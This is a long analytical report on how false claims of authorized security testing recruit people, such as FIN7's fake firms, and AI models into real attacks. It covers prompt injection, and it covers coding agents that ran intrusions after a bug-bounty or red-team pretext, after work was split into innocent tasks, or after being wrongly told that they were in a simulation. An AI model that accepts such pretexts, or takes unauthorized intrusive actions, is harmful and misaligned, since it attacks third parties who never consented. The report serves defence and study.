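# Security-testing requests as a way to recruit attackers against AI systems

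## What is a security-testing request, and how can it recruit an attacker?

A security-testing request asks someone to attack a computer system, or to build the means of attacking it, so that the owner can find and repair its weak points. Companies routinely make such requests, and security testers answer them for a living. But a person with no connection to the owner can make the same request, word for word, and then use the results against the owner. Such requests have already led both people and AI models to produce attacks for strangers. This report focuses on attacks on AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them act (send messages, buy things, edit files) as well as answer.

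### Attacking with permission

The standard security test is the penetration test, an agreed attack on a system, within set limits, to find weaknesses before others do. For example, a bank might pay a firm to try to reach its customer records from its public website. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave a full description in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for ordinary computer networks long before companies had AI agents to test. According to the guide, such a test often involves "launching real attacks on real systems and data" with the tools that attackers use. The testers plan, gather information about the target, attack it and report what they find. Scanning software can flag a possible weakness, but the testers have to exploit it to confirm it. A thorough test therefore tends to produce a working attack,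 meaning an input or program shown to succeed, rather than just a description of a weakness.

A security test differs from a break-in because the two sides agree to it in writing before it starts. Their agreement sets the scope, which lists the systems the test may touch and the methods it may use. NIST says the plan should list the permitted systems by network address and also list the forbidden ones, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If some of the client's systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The permission is called authorization, and it counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it for that system.

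NCC Group's *Example Authorisation Form* shows how a client authorizes a test by a commercial firm. NCC Group will not begin without written authorization, citing the computer-crime laws of Australia, Singapore and Japan. The client lists the addresses to attack, supplies test accounts, and must get permission from any outside host. The firm lists the addresses its own traffic will come from and warns that activity from any other address is not its authorized work.

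Red teaming is a looser term for playing the adversary to test a system. A red team might spend a month trying to reach a company's payroll by any route a thief would take. NIST's glossary entry for *red team* repeats a 2022 US government definition, in which the team's members are "authorized and organized" to imitate an attacker. In what NIST calls covert testing, upper management gives full permission but the IT staff aren't told, so that they respond as they would to a real attack. A requester who asks for secrecy may therefore be honest.

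For AI, red teaming means trying to make a model or agent break its rules. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and does not mention permission. Some of this work is open to the public. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and broke every model at least once. The contest was genuine, and several AI companies joined in the resulting research. Still, entrants in a contest normally deal with the host and take the host's word that the targets' owners have agreed.

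A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws, without an individual contract. It often comes with a safe harbor, the owner's published promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. GitHub, which hosts software projects, treats research that follows its bounty policy as "authorized" conduct under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. AI systems now attract bounties too. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) recounts how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 over a few weekends by testing customer-service chatbots. One weak point was the common feature that emails a customer a transcript of the chat, which De Ceukelaire could use to send phishing messages from the company's own address.

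### What there is to attack in an AI agent

Airlines, banks and shops now use AI agents to serve customers. Air India's agent handles about 40,000 queries a day, from booking changes to refund requests, according to a Microsoft promotional story about the airline. Such agents read whatever strangers send them, which creates a security risk.

Prompt injection is text placed where an AI agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the attacker instead of its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system passes each CV to a model for scoring. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. The model may comply, because it has no internal boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text. It only predicts the next token (a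 word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove this weakness, and advises designers to assume that a successful attacker could use any tool they connect to the model.

The hidden line in the CV is an indirect injection. The attacker plants it in outside material and need not be present when the agent runs, which *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes central to its definition. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report another example in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Testers from the security firm Blue41 sent €0.02 to a customer of the online bank Bunq and put instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the transfer description. The customer only had to ask about recent transactions for the assistant to read the instructions and become a channel for phishing.

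In a direct injection, the attacker poses as an ordinary customer and types into the chat, and the victim is the company that runs the agent. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a chatbot refuses to write a computer virus but writes one when the request is reworded, the reworded request is a jailbreak.

These problems persist. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

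The target can be harder to identify in these attacks than in attacks on networks, which matters a good deal for recruitment. A network attack needs an address, so the job comes with addresses, and NIST tells testers to check that the public ones on the client's list belong to the client. An attack on an agent may be a few sentences of ordinary English that don't identify whose agent they are for. The person who writes them may need no programming, and the job can look like copywriting to them.

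### Three parties, one of them absent

A security-testing request involves three parties. The requester asks for an attack and says it is for a security test. The attack-maker is the person, firm or AI model asked to produce it. The target owner owns the system the attack would work against, and the other two need the owner's permission. In an honest test, the requester is the target owner or has the owner's authorization. A testing pretext is a false claim that the work is part of an authorized test, contest or study.

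An attack-maker may have little evidence for judging whether a security-testing request is genuine. In an invented example, a man with no connection to an airline hires a freelancer who writes test material for chatbots. He asks her for twenty customer messages that make "our" booking agent, which is actually the airline's, issue refunds that its rules forbid. He says that the agent goes live next month and that his team wants to find the holes first, and he gives her a chat window to practice on. She spends a weekend on the job, gets eight messages to work, and sends them to him with a note on each, and he pays promptly.

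The freelancer would have written the same messages, tested them in the same way and charged the same fee if the client had been the airline. Whether the job was a service or a fraud depended on whether the airline had authorized it, and the airline was not part of the conversation. The central difficulty is that permission comes from a third party, and the attack-maker cannot tell from the task whether it was given.

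Details of the task can suggest whether the client is honest, but they don't show the freelancer what the airline has or has not agreed to. A normal penetration test ends in a report that rates the risks and recommends repairs, so it is odd for a client to want only the messages and have no interest in why they work. But a company with its own engineers might order exactly that. The freelancer could ask for a signed plan of the kind NIST describes, and she probably should, though a small, honest client may not have one and a dishonest client can sign one.

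The example is invented, but real models have the weakness it shows. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five widely used models on 100 scripts in which customers try to get concessions they are not owed, across ten kinds of customer service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The study has limits that weaken this evidence somewhat. The models had no tools and gave only one reply to each script, so the study measured what they would agree to, and no money moved. Two of the five models also served as graders, and all five date from 2025 or earlier.

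*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) comes closer to a real refund desk because its simulated customer-service agent had tools. False records in the case file led the agent to grant a customer at least $300 in store credit, though its limit was $100 per incident. This case study shows that text an agent reads can lead it to exceed its limit on issuing credit, but a single case in a test environment doesn't show how often a deployed agent would fail.

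### Four situations that look alike

The airline can end up facing the same eight messages by several routes, and the routes call for different remedies.

In the story, the freelancer believes the client, which makes her a deceived attack-maker. The sections that follow are mainly about her, the contest entrant, and the AI model that could take her place. If the client put the same request to a chatbot instead, the claim about "our" agent would be just more text in the conversation, and the model could not check it unless someone had given it a way to look things up. Calling a model "deceived" means only that the false claim led it to produce an attack it would otherwise have refused to produce, whatever the model believes.

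Now suppose the freelancer guesses at the start that the client has no connection with any airline, and takes the job anyway. She is a willing attack-maker, and the pretext now serves as her cover. If a platform or a court asks, she can point to the client's message about testing "our" agent, wording the two of them may even have agreed on beforehand. Her correspondence could be identical to that of a freelancer who was fooled. Warnings and training might help the freelancer who was fooled, but they wouldn't stop this one. A check on who owns the agent would hinder both, which is a reason to consider willing attack-makers even though deception is the main topic.

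Without a client, the freelancer might be a passenger with a delayed flight. She notices that the airline's agent seems easy to manipulate, tries a message to see what happens, and reports the result to the airline without keeping a refund. She has no permission and doesn't pretend to have any. She is a good-faith researcher who needs to avoid being mistaken for a thief, which is nearly the reverse of the airline's problem. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations, defines good-faith security research as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used mainly to make systems safer.

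Protection for people like her has been patchy. Researchers writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI examined the policies of seven top AI developers in 2024 and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a separate safe harbor for AI research. Organizations that opt in commit to treating good-faith testing of their AI as authorized, but opting in does not widen the scope of their programs. If the airline has not opted in, or its program does not cover the booking agent, the passenger is still relying on the airline's goodwill.

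In the last variant, the client really is the airline. The authorization is valid, the freelancer does honest work, and the eight messages go into a report. Then a copy leaks through a stolen laptop or a contractor who resells old findings. The leak gives usable attack text to someone the owner never chose, possibly before the owner has fixed anything. This differs from deliberate publication, as when Vissers and Van hamme described their Bunq test openly because they thought other banks had the same problem. No check on the requester would have prevented the leak, since the requester told the truth. The relevant safeguards are those NIST lists for outside testers, who should sign confidentiality agreements and carefully store, send and delete what they collect.

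## How have fake testing jobs drawn people into real attacks?

FIN7, a criminal group that stole payment-card data from American restaurants and hotels, hired some of its hackers by telling them they would be penetration testers. It invented security firms to employ them, first Combi Security and later Bastion Secure. The evidence about both is unusually good because three members of the group pleaded guilty in US courts and someone Bastion Secure recruited showed the firm's software to investigators. The targets were ordinary company networks rather than AI agents, so the case is evidence of how a testing pretext recruits people but doesn't show how AI systems fail.

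### Combi Security

FIN7 usually broke in by email. For example, someone would send a restaurant manager a complaint about food poisoning and attach a file that supposedly gave the details. Someone might then phone to make sure the manager opened it. The file installed malware that let FIN7 search the company's network from abroad for payment terminals and copy card numbers from them. In the United States alone, it took more than 20 million card records from over 3,600 business locations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Member of Hacking Group Sentenced*.

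FIN7 needed staff to steal on this scale, and a prosecutors' memo cited by Satter (2021) for Reuters put the group at over 70 people, with one unit writing malware and another exploiting the victims' machines. The group recruited partly through Combi Security. *On the Hunt for FIN7* (Carr, Goody and colleagues, 2018) describes an old copy of the firm's website, which called it one of "the world leaders" in protecting large information systems and listed headquarters in Moscow, Haifa and Odessa. The paper also reports finding the firm's job ads on popular Russian, Ukrainian and Uzbek recruitment sites. Combi Security had no genuine customers, and the US Department of Justice noticed that the clients named on its website included American companies FIN7 had attacked.

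According to the indictment in *United States v Kolpakov* (2018), filed in federal court in Seattle, FIN7 interviewed applicants on a private group-chat server and told them that they would be testing clients' networks. In January 2017, for example, one member introduced himself to a new recruit, explained the pay arrangements and said that Andrii Kolpakov would be the recruit's supervisor. The group managed its break-ins with Jira, a program that software teams use to track tasks. Each victim company had its own entry, where staff posted stolen passwords and maps of its network. Apart from the contents of those entries, the working arrangements would have looked much like those at any small software firm.

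### What the staff knew

The court records are clearest about three fairly senior men. Fedir Hladyr, the group's systems administrator, was sentenced to ten years in prison. He had joined through Combi, and the US Department of Justice says he admitted in his plea agreement that he quickly realized the company was part of a criminal enterprise. He stayed, and his lawyer told the court that he had felt compelled to in order to provide for his son, according to CyberScoop's *FIN7 'technical guru' sentenced to 10 years in prison*.

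Kolpakov's state of mind was more disputed. He said he had answered a classified ad for what he thought was a legitimate security job, and his lawyer said he had joined unwittingly and was then "backed into a corner." Prosecutors answered that the truth would have been obvious to such a key employee, and that FIN7 used the Combi name partly to give its workers plausible deniability. The Record's *FIN7 manager sentenced to 7 years for role in global hacking scheme* (2021) reports both accounts. By the end, Kolpakov was training recruits and running a team of hackers. His guilty plea to two conspiracy charges means he knowingly took part at some point, but it doesn't establish what he believed when he answered the ad.

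The third man, Denys Iarmak, was sentenced to five years in prison. FIN7 called him a "pen tester". He kept working for the group after he learned that other members had been arrested, and it paid him far more than he could have earned from honest work of the same kind in Ukraine.

The evidence is much thinner for everyone below them. CyberScoop's *Andrii Kolpakov, who supervised hackers for FIN7, sentenced to 7 years* reports that it remains unclear whether all of the roughly 70 people involved realized they were breaking US law. Carr and colleagues thought that some may have been unaware because the ads looked so legitimate. The indictment's claim that FIN7 lied to recruits is only an allegation, and the three guilty pleas did not require proof that any particular junior employee had broken into a network in good faith. Hladyr's admission is the firmest evidence there is. The false job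 brought him into the group, and he kept working for it well after he stopped believing the job was legitimate.

### Bastion Secure

After US prosecutors made the Combi story public in August 2018, FIN7 seems to have switched to other company names. Kaspersky's *FIN7.5* describes a supposed testing company, linked to the group by a domain registration record, that advertised on freelance and remote-work sites. The company had copied its web text from at least seven real firms, and it claimed to be wholly owned by the Russian government while giving its address as Trump Tower in New York. Kaspersky nevertheless found people who listed the company on their resumes, and believed some may not have known they were working for criminals.

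Bastion Secure was a more convincing fake. Gemini Advisory, an intelligence firm owned by Recorded Future, exposed it in October 2021, and Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* describes the deception in detail. The name resembled those of two real companies that sell physical security, so an applicant who searched for it would find genuine businesses. One of its listed offices was the former address of a third, defunct Bastion company in Gateshead, England, and the others were in large shared office buildings in Moscow, Tel Aviv and Hong Kong. Most of the website was copied from that of Convergent Network Solutions, a legitimate security firm, and the page code still contained that firm's phone number. The copied site also credited Bastion with an award from the trade publication SC Media. SC Media's *Were you duped into working for a cybercriminal gang?* (2021)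 states that Bastion did not win it.

Bastion advertised for system administrators on ordinary Russian and Ukrainian job sites. On its own site, it also sought programmers and reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works. Gemini's source contacted Bastion's "HR representative" and went through three stages of hiring.

Bastion first interviewed the source by text message on Telegram, which was slightly odd for a first professional contact but hardly alarming in a region where many people use the app. It then told the source to expect test assignments, a contract and a non-disclosure agreement.

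In the second stage, the source installed some software and did practice tasks typical for a system administrator. Bastion offered to teach new hires about security, and when the source accepted, Bastion sent tools that could be used for either legitimate security testing or crime. Such tools were unusual for a system administrator, but the promised training explained why Bastion had sent them.

The third stage was a "real" assignment. Bastion gave the source access to the network of a "client company" and asked them to run a script that would collect information about its administrators, shared files and backups. Bastion didn't explain how it had got into the network, and it supplied no legal documents or anything like the signed plan that NIST expects before a test begins. The interest in backups also suggested ransomware, which gangs were turning to at the time and which locks a victim's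 files until the victim pays. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying, so attackers want to find the backups first.

The source now became very suspicious, and some earlier details looked worse. Bastion had threatened a heavy fine for installing antivirus software on the work machine and had insisted on particular tools to avoid detection. Its software carried a license in the name of "Checkpoint Software Inc", a name close to that of a real security company, Check Point Software Technologies.

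Analysts at Gemini and Recorded Future then examined the files and found that a program called "Command Manager" was a disguised control panel for Carbanak, the malware that FIN7 had used for years to run infected computers remotely. Another file launched a second tool that researchers had already traced to the group. By deceiving its recruit, FIN7 had given its own tools to someone who had no reason to keep them secret.

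This is strong evidence that FIN7 was behind Bastion, and Microsoft researchers reported similar findings the same month. It is weaker evidence about how an ordinary applicant would have fared. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Group Lures Cyber Pros With Fake Jobs* says the source approached Gemini to describe being recruited, but The Record's *Cybercrime gang sets up fake company to hire security experts* says a Gemini partner went through the process to study the company. Someone doing that would have been suspicious from the start. The account also stops at the assignment and doesn't describe a completed attack. Gemini had "high confidence" that Bastion was recruiting unwitting specialists into ransomware attacks, but it based that judgment on Bastion's tools and FIN7's history rather than on a count of people Bastion had fooled.

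### Why FIN7 bothered

Gemini's explanation is that unwitting recruits cost less than knowing accomplices. Bastion's ads offered $800 to $1,200 a month, a plausible starting salary for such work in post-Soviet countries. Ransoms could run to millions of dollars, and an accomplice who knew the work was criminal would expect a share.

Pay at Conti, another ransomware gang, gives some idea of what a share of a ransom was worth. Conti's negotiators received 0.5% to 1% of each ransom, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022). A negotiator would therefore have earned $5,000 to $10,000 from a $1 million ransom, or between four months' and a year's pay at Bastion.

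But cheap labor can't be the whole explanation, because FIN7 sometimes paid well. Kolpakov made about $75,000, or nearly $2,900 a month over the period prosecutors described. His plea deal noted that this was far above the going rate for honest work in Ukraine, as did the case against Iarmak. Both men were experienced by the end, so the group may have paid recruits an ordinary wage and spent more on the people it wanted to keep.

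Christopher Glyer, one of the Microsoft researchers, pointed out that a front company also let FIN7 recruit openly, and so from a much wider pool. His colleague Nick Carr added that the employment paperwork collected personal details, which helped the gang screen out undercover police.

FIN7 appears to have used this method again. In May 2023 the US attorney in Seattle said the group was "an entity no more". A year later, Krebs on Security (2024) reported that it was active again and that the security firm Silent Push had found another sham security company, called Cybercloudsec, among its new websites. It is unknown whether anyone took a job there.

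### Conti's "software for pentesters"

Conti used a similar story on some of its programmers. The evidence comes from hundreds of thousands of internal chat messages, which began leaking in February 2022 after the gang declared its support for the Russian government. Check Point Research studied the messages. The messages are candid because their writers expected privacy, but they are incomplete, and nobody has tested them as a court would.

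Conti's recruiters bought unauthorized access to the resumes on a large Russian job site and emailed promising candidates. In one interview for a coding job, a manager told the candidate that "the main direction of the company is software for pentesters" and that everyone there was anonymous. Writing software for penetration testers is a legitimate trade, and the manager's explanation also accounted for the two things most likely to worry a programmer: code that looked like an attack tool and anonymous colleagues.

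One programmer, known as Zulas, had probably written the server software for Trickbot, malware that Conti relied on, but he seemed unaware of this. He gave his real name in the chat and wondered why the team went to such lengths to hide its members' identities. His manager told him he was working on an advertising analytics system. Zulas's case shows that a recruiter may not need a testing pretext if the programmer sees little enough of the project.

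Conti's leader, who went by the name Stern, explained in another chat what happened when such people found out. A coder would work on one module for a long time without understanding the whole project, then get an offer of higher pay on realizing what it was for. Nothing bad had happened by then, so the coder's fear of being caught had faded and only conscience remained as a reason to leave. Stern implied that most people stayed. His account should be treated with some caution, because he was describing his own methods and Threatpost reported high turnover at Conti. Still, it fits what Hladyr's lawyer said about Hladyr, and it suggests that the deception only has to last until the recruit has something to lose.

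### The signs, and who could see them

The fake firms were believable mainly because so much about them was ordinary. They advertised on the usual job sites, held interviews and set trial tasks, and Bastion at least offered unremarkable pay. Glyer adds that video interviews and meetings with several team members can also make such an organization convincing. Posing as penetration testing firms helped too, because real ones have honest reasons for staff to use hacking tools and avoid antivirus software, which a bookkeeping firm would struggle to explain. Recruits therefore had an innocent explanation for things that should have worried them.

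In his essay *CrimeOps* (2020), the security researcher known as The Grugq argues that any penetration tester who took part in FIN7's operations would have known the work was not legitimate. Real tests have a start date, a kickoff meeting and an agreed length, and the customer supplies information about its systems. FIN7's staff also collected card numbers in a file named "loot". The Grugq's favorite piece of evidence is that FIN7's work lacked the usual final report.

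This argument is persuasive about experienced testers who broke into networks themselves, but less so about the people Bastion was looking for. A system administrator who has never worked on a test, and whose employer has promised to teach the subject, may not know to expect a kickoff meeting. Other recruits never dealt with a victim's network directly. FIN7 employed interpreters and developers as well as hackers, and Stas Alforov of Gemini told SC Media that it would be quite easy to hire a programmer for a seemingly legitimate task that formed part of a crime. People who saw less of the operation could go on believing the cover story for longer.

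The freelancer in the airline example sees less than almost anyone at FIN7 did. She has no access to a stranger's network and will never come across stolen card data, so her job would lack most of the signs that could have warned a FIN7 recruit.

Even recruits who know the signs of a fake job may have reasons to ignore them. Gabby DeMercurio, who directs attack testing at the security firm Coalfire, said that normal employees don't usually ask whether their work is legal. Carr thought some people would suspect the truth but be glad to have the company's name to give their families. The availability of other work also matters. After sanctions cut legitimate technology jobs in Russia, a Check Point specialist told SC Media that even Conti's unwitting employees would probably stay in cybercrime once they understood what they were doing.

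The lack of contact with the client seems the most useful warning sign, because a recruit can notice it without technical knowledge or a view of the whole operation. Testing firms normally talk to their clients throughout a job about its limits and progress. DeMercurio warned testers to beware of having a "handler", who passes on targets and expects results, in place of a customer contact. Getting the target's real owner to confirm a test by phone is harder than copying a website or inventing a contract. Combi had even publicly listed some of its victims as clients. A recruit who independently found the phone number of one of those companies and asked a senior manager about the test could have learned that the company hadn't arranged one. Asking the IT staff wouldn't have been enough, because they wouldn't know about a covert test.

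## Where has the claim of an authorized test worked on AI models?

Since 2025, attackers have been telling AI models much the same story that FIN7 told its recruits, that the work is an authorized security test, and the models have often complied. The evidence is in one respect better than it was for FIN7, because several of these attackers used coding agents, which are AI models that can write code and run commands on a computer. These agents keep a log of each session, so anyone who recovers the log can read the false claim, the model's answer and the commands that followed.

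### Contest players and students

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two groups that tried pretexts on Gemini, Google's AI model. One, which Google linked to China, asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that someone had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. The user then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, where entrants break into practice systems to find hidden text, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The user seems to have learned from this and later made the same claim in requests about phishing and about breaking into particular email services.

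A security contest is a convenient cover because its practice systems exist for people to attack. The owner's permission is not in doubt, as it might be if someone claimed to be testing a bank. Google acknowledged that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

The other group, which works for the Iranian state, had requests refused while developing malware. Its members posed as students finishing a university project, or as people writing an article on security. Google doesn't make clear how much these stories helped. The group also revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained them. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. It says it shut down the accounts and other assets of both groups and trained Gemini to refuse such requests.

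### GTG-1002

The same month, the AI developer Anthropic reported a much larger operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the coding agent Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

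The operators told Claude, the model behind Claude Code, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic says this role-play was key to getting Claude to take part. An operator then entered a target, and software the group had built directed Claude to map the target's systems, find a weakness and write a program to exploit it. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then entered the network, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

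Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. It based the estimate partly on the speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second. The estimate doesn't measure how much harder the group would have found the attacks without Claude. The operators also had to spend time checking Claude's results, because it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

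The pretext worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

Several security specialists were unconvinced by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same intruder. He also thought the techniques were ordinary. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an academic also objected to the missing evidence. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports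 that some critics called the story "made up".

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, had a different objection, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The Melbourne academic's experience gave Tentler some support, because Claude Code had refused a plain request for a hacking program.

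### Splitting the work

Besides inventing an employer, GTG-1002 used software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the whole attack and selected the next job.

Conti had kept its programmer Zulas uninformed in much the same way, by showing him only part of the project. A testing pretext gives suspicious work an innocent explanation, while splitting the work into small tasks leaves less to explain. Either method can fail without the other failing. A model may reject an implausible claim, but an instance that receives one password to check may find nothing to object to. Anthropic doesn't say how much of GTG-1002's success came from each method.

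Other attackers have used the technique since. In August 2026, Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, reported that some attackers had spread risky work across several sessions and files. One platform, which Talos calls Hephaestus, used neutral verbs to describe its jobs so the agents carrying them out wouldn't recognize what they were part of.

Some tasks in an attack are ordinary enough that the attacker needs no cover story to get a model's help. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes Bissa Scanner, an operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. Its operator used Claude Code to read and repair the scanning software, and researchers found no sign of a jailbreak.

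The same digest covers EvilTokens, a commercial phishing service that combined splitting with a pretext. It had an OpenAI model translate stolen emails, a job that would look innocent to anyone monitoring it. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for the more incriminating work of planning and writing fraudulent emails. The service used built-in instructions to tell the open-weight models that they were helping with an authorized test, so its customers didn't have to invent a pretext or even know that there was one.

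Splitting the work works less well against the model's developer, who can examine all the pieces together, as Anthropic eventually did. An attacker can reduce the risk of detection by using several developers' models, so that no single company sees the whole job.

### The Mexican government breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government organizations using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the attack when it found records of it online, including long conversations with Claude.

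Early press accounts differ on the scale. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, for example, counted ten agencies and a financial institution. Gambit published a fuller technical report in April, which SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) summarizes. The later count is nine organizations, including the federal tax authority, which lost 195 million taxpayer records, and Mexico City's registry, which lost about 220 million civil records.

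The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty and asked for a penetration test of the tax authority, with instructions that included deleting logs and command history. According to the transcript reported by Claims Journal, Claude called these instructions red flags and replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". Honest testers document what they do so that they can report it. Claude noticed that the job did not match normal practice, as The Grugq thought any experienced tester at FIN7 would have.

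The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude Code a long written guide to penetration testing, which it stored among the project's standing instructions and loaded again in later sessions. About 40 minutes after Claude's first refusal, the attacker was running commands on a live government server. An Anthropic representative said Claude still refused some requests after that. But over 34 sessions, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands.

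The bug bounty story doesn't fully explain Claude's compliance. Claude resisted when the attacker offered little beyond this story, and complied after receiving the guide, which also contained no evidence of permission. The guide may have worked by making attack techniques look like a normal part of the project, but the records don't show why Claude changed course.

The attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyze data from the break-ins. A program sent it data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, and it produced 2,597 reports on them. Those figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to the press in February that its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. OpenAI may have been referring to other requests, since summarizing a server's settings looks much less like an attack than breaking into it.

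Some of the supposed victims dispute the story. According to SC Media, the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the tax authority also dismissed the report. But a second security firm, Dragos, examined part of the evidence. Its *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI, from the intrusion at the water utility that serves Monterrey. After the attacker got into the utility's office network, Claude identified a system connected to the industrial equipment and tried many passwords on it, without success. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered, so its findings support the account but aren't fully independent.

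Check Point Research sees the Mexican case as similar in design to GTG-1002, but with the forensic record that Anthropic's report lacked. The Mexican case makes Anthropic's account more plausible because it shows that such an operation is possible, though it doesn't confirm who was behind GTG-1002 or what they stole.

### What attackers' own logs show

Tentler doubted that models would do for attackers what they refuse to do for others. Logs from ordinary criminals make that doubt easier to assess. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, uses logs from a server owned by a friend of the research group. The friend had discovered an intruder using the server to attack other companies. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, there, so the friend could copy the complete logs. They covered more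 than 1,000 sessions and breaches of at least 14 companies.

The attacker presented every request as part of an authorized red-team exercise. Across the sessions, the logs recorded nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex. Each time, the attacker softened the wording, stressed the supposed authorization more and tried again. In one session the attacker asked, ostensibly for security research, how much ransom the stolen data might be worth, and Claude ranked the victims by dollar value. An honest tester might estimate what a breach would cost a client, but would have little reason to compare what several unrelated companies would pay.

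HEAL Security adds that the attacker often supported the claim with engagement documents written by AI. If so, an attacker could use a chatbot to produce the kind of signed plan that might reassure a cautious freelancer.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that many of the attacker's prompts were vague, showed little skill and left Claude to fill in the details. OALABS's researchers ran into several policy violations when they used Claude to build a tool for reading the logs. Evidently, honest users can meet refusals that an attacker with a good story avoids. That would explain Tentler's experience even if Anthropic's account is true. The models in the logs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation old by then, and newer ones may respond differently. One of the OALABS researchers also doubted that people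 could reliably tell real red-team work from crime, and opposed stricter refusals that would hinder honest testers.

Talos drew on a wider collection of prompt logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found that claiming to own the equipment was enough in many cases, and that calling the job a contest or a bug bounty often worked too. It doesn't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate from its findings.

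In one of its examples, a model became suspicious too late. A user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defenses. The model asked about the target, accepted the answer and built the tool. The user then started mentioning Android TVs, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model objected repeatedly, though the user insisted that the devices were virtual machines (simulated computers), but by then the user already had the basic tool. Bastion Secure's recruit had also become suspicious partway through, but before giving the gang anything it could use against a victim.

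A false claim of ownership can work outside security testing too. In another set of logs, a user was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model warned that the messages came close to phishing. The user replied that the addresses belonged to past members of their own website. The model withdrew its objection and suggested an innocent reason for the file names that had pointed to other sources for the addresses.

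In July 2026, Ayush Panwar of the security firm CloudSEK reported that a Chinese-speaking criminal had run Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents against websites and cryptocurrency businesses. The criminal began every job with the same statement that the target was authorized, changing only the domain name, and never supplied proof. The criminal also turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve the agents' actions. The working files, left on a server that anyone could browse, listed about 12,000 administrator accounts that the criminal had secretly created on nearly 9,000 websites.

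Panwar calls the repeated statement a jailbreak but doesn't show what the agents would have done without it. Most of those accounts also came from an automated program for breaking into WordPress sites, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to the pretext. A developer comparing the sessions might still notice one customer claiming permission from dozens of unrelated companies in identical words, but a model with access to only one session couldn't.

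### When the false statement was a mistake

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked real organizations after Anthropic had mistakenly told them that they were in a simulation. Anthropic was measuring their hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

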